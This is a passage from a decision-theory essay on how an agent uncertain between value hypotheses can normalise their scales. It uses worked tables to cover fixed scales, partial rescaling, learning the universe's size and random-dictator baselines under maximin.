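Fixed proportions require the agent to compare units across hypotheses, which range normalization was meant to avoid. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch 2012) divides bargaining solutions into two groups. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers whose sizes can't be compared between people, while the egalitarian solution treats them as measuring something real, such as willingness to pay. An agent who fixes her scale starts with the first view and then acts as if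 she held the second. From then on, she treats eight units of hypothesis 2 as equal to one unit of hypothesis 1, based only on a menu she once had.

The choice of date can make a large difference. The table shows what she does once all five options are available, depending on which of them she had when she set the scale.

| Options when she set the scale | Lottery | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
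|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A with 78%, E with 22% | 7.81 | 55.0 |
| A, B, C, D | A with 67%, E with 33% | 6.67 | 73.3 |
| A, B, C, D, E | A with 50%, E with 50% | 5.00 | 100.0 |

Three agents with the same hypotheses and the same options now act differently because their options arrived in different orders, and it is hard to see why the order should matter. Taking the range on an early date can also leave out a hypothesis altogether. If a third hypothesis assigned the same value to A, B, C and D, its range on that date was zero, so the agent can't scale it when E arrives, even if the hypothesis assigns E a very different value.

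### Partial rescaling

An agent could compromise by letting new options change the scale, but by less than full rescaling would. Nakamura suggests a formula for people that divides each person's utility by a power of the most she could get:

**rescaled utility = u / bᵖ**

Here b is the person's maximum utility above the status quo, and p lies between 0 and 1. Utilities are unchanged at p = 0 and fully rescaled at p = 1. Nakamura interprets p as the degree to which people are responsible for their abilities and leaves the general family to future research. He knows of only one earlier treatment of such a parameter, by Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch in 2018, whose family of solutions includes both the egalitarian and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

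In the running example, suppose the scale is first fixed on A to D. Adding E raises the highest score under hypothesis 2 from 1 to 2, so the agent divides all scores under that hypothesis by 2ᵖ.

| p | Lottery | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A with 67%, E with 33% | 6.67 | 73.3 |
| ½ | A with 59%, E with 41% | 5.86 | 86.3 |
| 1 | A with 50%, E with 50% | 5.00 | 100.0 |

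Adding E benefits both hypotheses as long as p is below about 0.72, but the agent gives up the guarantee that each hypothesis gets at least half its current range. At p = ½, hypothesis 2 gets only 41% of its current range.

Partial rescaling doesn't remove the need for a starting scale. Suppose the agent sets p at ½ and applies the formula to the original numbers, measured from the worst values. She chooses A with probability 80% and E otherwise. If she first divides the values under hypothesis 2 by 100, the probability of A falls to 29%. Only full rescaling cancels the units completely. Nakamura can use smaller values of p because he assumes that people's utilities are already comparable, but the agent has to take a scale from some earlier menu. She also has to choose p, and Nakamura's interpretation doesn't help her choose it, because hypotheses aren't responsible for their ranges.

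### Learning the size of the universe

New information can have the same effect as a new option. In a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Dai asked what happens if an agent rescales her value hypotheses while unsure how large the universe is and then finds out. She will put almost all her effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out larger than she expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller.

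Dai was discussing a method that adds scores. To see what maximin does, suppose the universe is equally likely to have room for 1 unit of happiness or 1,000. The agent divides her effort between total utilitarianism and a rival view. A share x of her effort gains total utilitarianism x units in the small universe and 1,000x in the large one. The rival view gains 1 − x in either universe. Before she learns the size, the range of expected gains is 500.5 for total utilitarianism and 1 for the rival.

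| How she decides | Share for total utilitarianism if large | Share if small | Expected score of total utilitarianism | Expected score of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds scores on the old scale after learning | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Maximin on the old scale after learning | 33% | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Maximin on a new scale after learning | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximin over policies before learning | 67% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

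If she keeps the old scale but waits to apply maximin until she knows the size, the swing is in the opposite direction to Dai's. In the small universe, total utilitarianism scores only 0.002 even with a full share, so maximin gives it nearly everything, though this barely raises the lower score. This method is the worst in the table for both hypotheses.

Choosing a policy in advance gives better results under both hypotheses than the other maximin methods do. Under total utilitarianism, the stakes are a thousand times higher in the large universe than in the small one, while under the rival they are equal. The best policy therefore gives total utilitarianism most of the effort if the universe is large and none if it is small. This large swing is a sensible trade before the agent learns the universe's size, but it can look strange afterward. If she learns that the universe is small, she gives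 total utilitarianism nothing because of a large universe that doesn't exist, even though her opinion of the theory hasn't changed. This again conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

In reply to Dai, Armstrong tried a separate scale for each possible universe size (the third row of the table). He immediately saw that this was flawed, because the average of the separately rescaled utilities isn't the original utility on a new scale. In the example, a full share in the small universe and a full share in the large one would both score 1 for total utilitarianism. A 60% share in the small universe would then rank above a 50% share in the large one, even though the second contains more than 800 times as much happiness. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think about it more.

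A separate scale thus changes what the hypothesis values as well as how much it counts, which ordinary range normalization never does.

### Finding the best and worst policies

If decisions are independent and their values add up, an agent can find the range over policies without valuing every policy. She finds each decision's range and adds the ranges together, as with Monday and Tuesday, where 10 + 1 gave 11. This saves a lot of work because the number of policies grows so quickly. Ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 policies, but she only has to value twenty options.

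The shortcut fails when an early choice changes what she can do later. She then has to search through whole plans, and she may miss the extremes. If one plan in a million is the best under some hypothesis, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Overlooking the best option under a hypothesis biases maximin in the opposite direction from overlooking the worst. If the agent overlooks E, the scores under hypothesis 2 come out too high, and she picks B when she should pick C. If she overlooks a terrible option such as F, those scores come out too low, and she favors hypothesis 2 too much. An agent who searches harder for disasters than for opportunities will therefore tend to neglect the hypotheses on which disasters are possible, which is presumably the opposite of what she wants.

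She would also never consider some of the policies she would have to find. A person could spend her whole life trying to cause as much suffering as possible, and that policy sets the bottom of the utilitarian range. The reader who proposed the dollar scale wanted to keep such remote possibilities from determining behavior. The comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also include the complaint that range normalization gives overwhelming weight to theories in which no outcome happens to count as bad. Such a theory has no remote disaster to widen its range, so ordinary gains and losses look large on its scale.

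Armstrong's later method measures each hypothesis's range from the random dictator policy, rather than from the hypothesis's worst policy, up to its best policy. The agent then has to find only the best policy for each hypothesis, and the baseline never includes anything that scores poorly under every hypothesis.

We can adapt this method to maximin by setting zero at the random dictator's result. In the running example, that is a coin toss between A and D, worth 5 under hypothesis 1 and 60 under hypothesis 2. The best values are 5 and 40 units higher, so the exchange rate is still eight to one and the agent chooses the same mix of B and C as before. But gaining F no longer changes her choice, because F is not the best option under any hypothesis and so affects neither the baseline nor the best values. E would still change the scale, since it is the best option under hypothesis 2.

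Armstrong points out a drawback when the hypotheses have unequal credences. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of hypothesis 1. The random dictator then nearly always picks A, so the gap to the best policy shrinks to 1 unit under hypothesis 1 and grows to 72 under hypothesis 2. Dividing by these gaps makes hypothesis 1 count nine times more, relative to hypothesis 2, than it would on the ordinary range scale. If she then weights the scores by credence and adds them, hypothesis 1 gains another factor of nine, so her 9-to-1 confidence gives it an 81-to-1 advantage. An agent who uses maximin can avoid this by giving every hypothesis the same chance of being the dictator, but her credences then have no effect on the scale or the choice.
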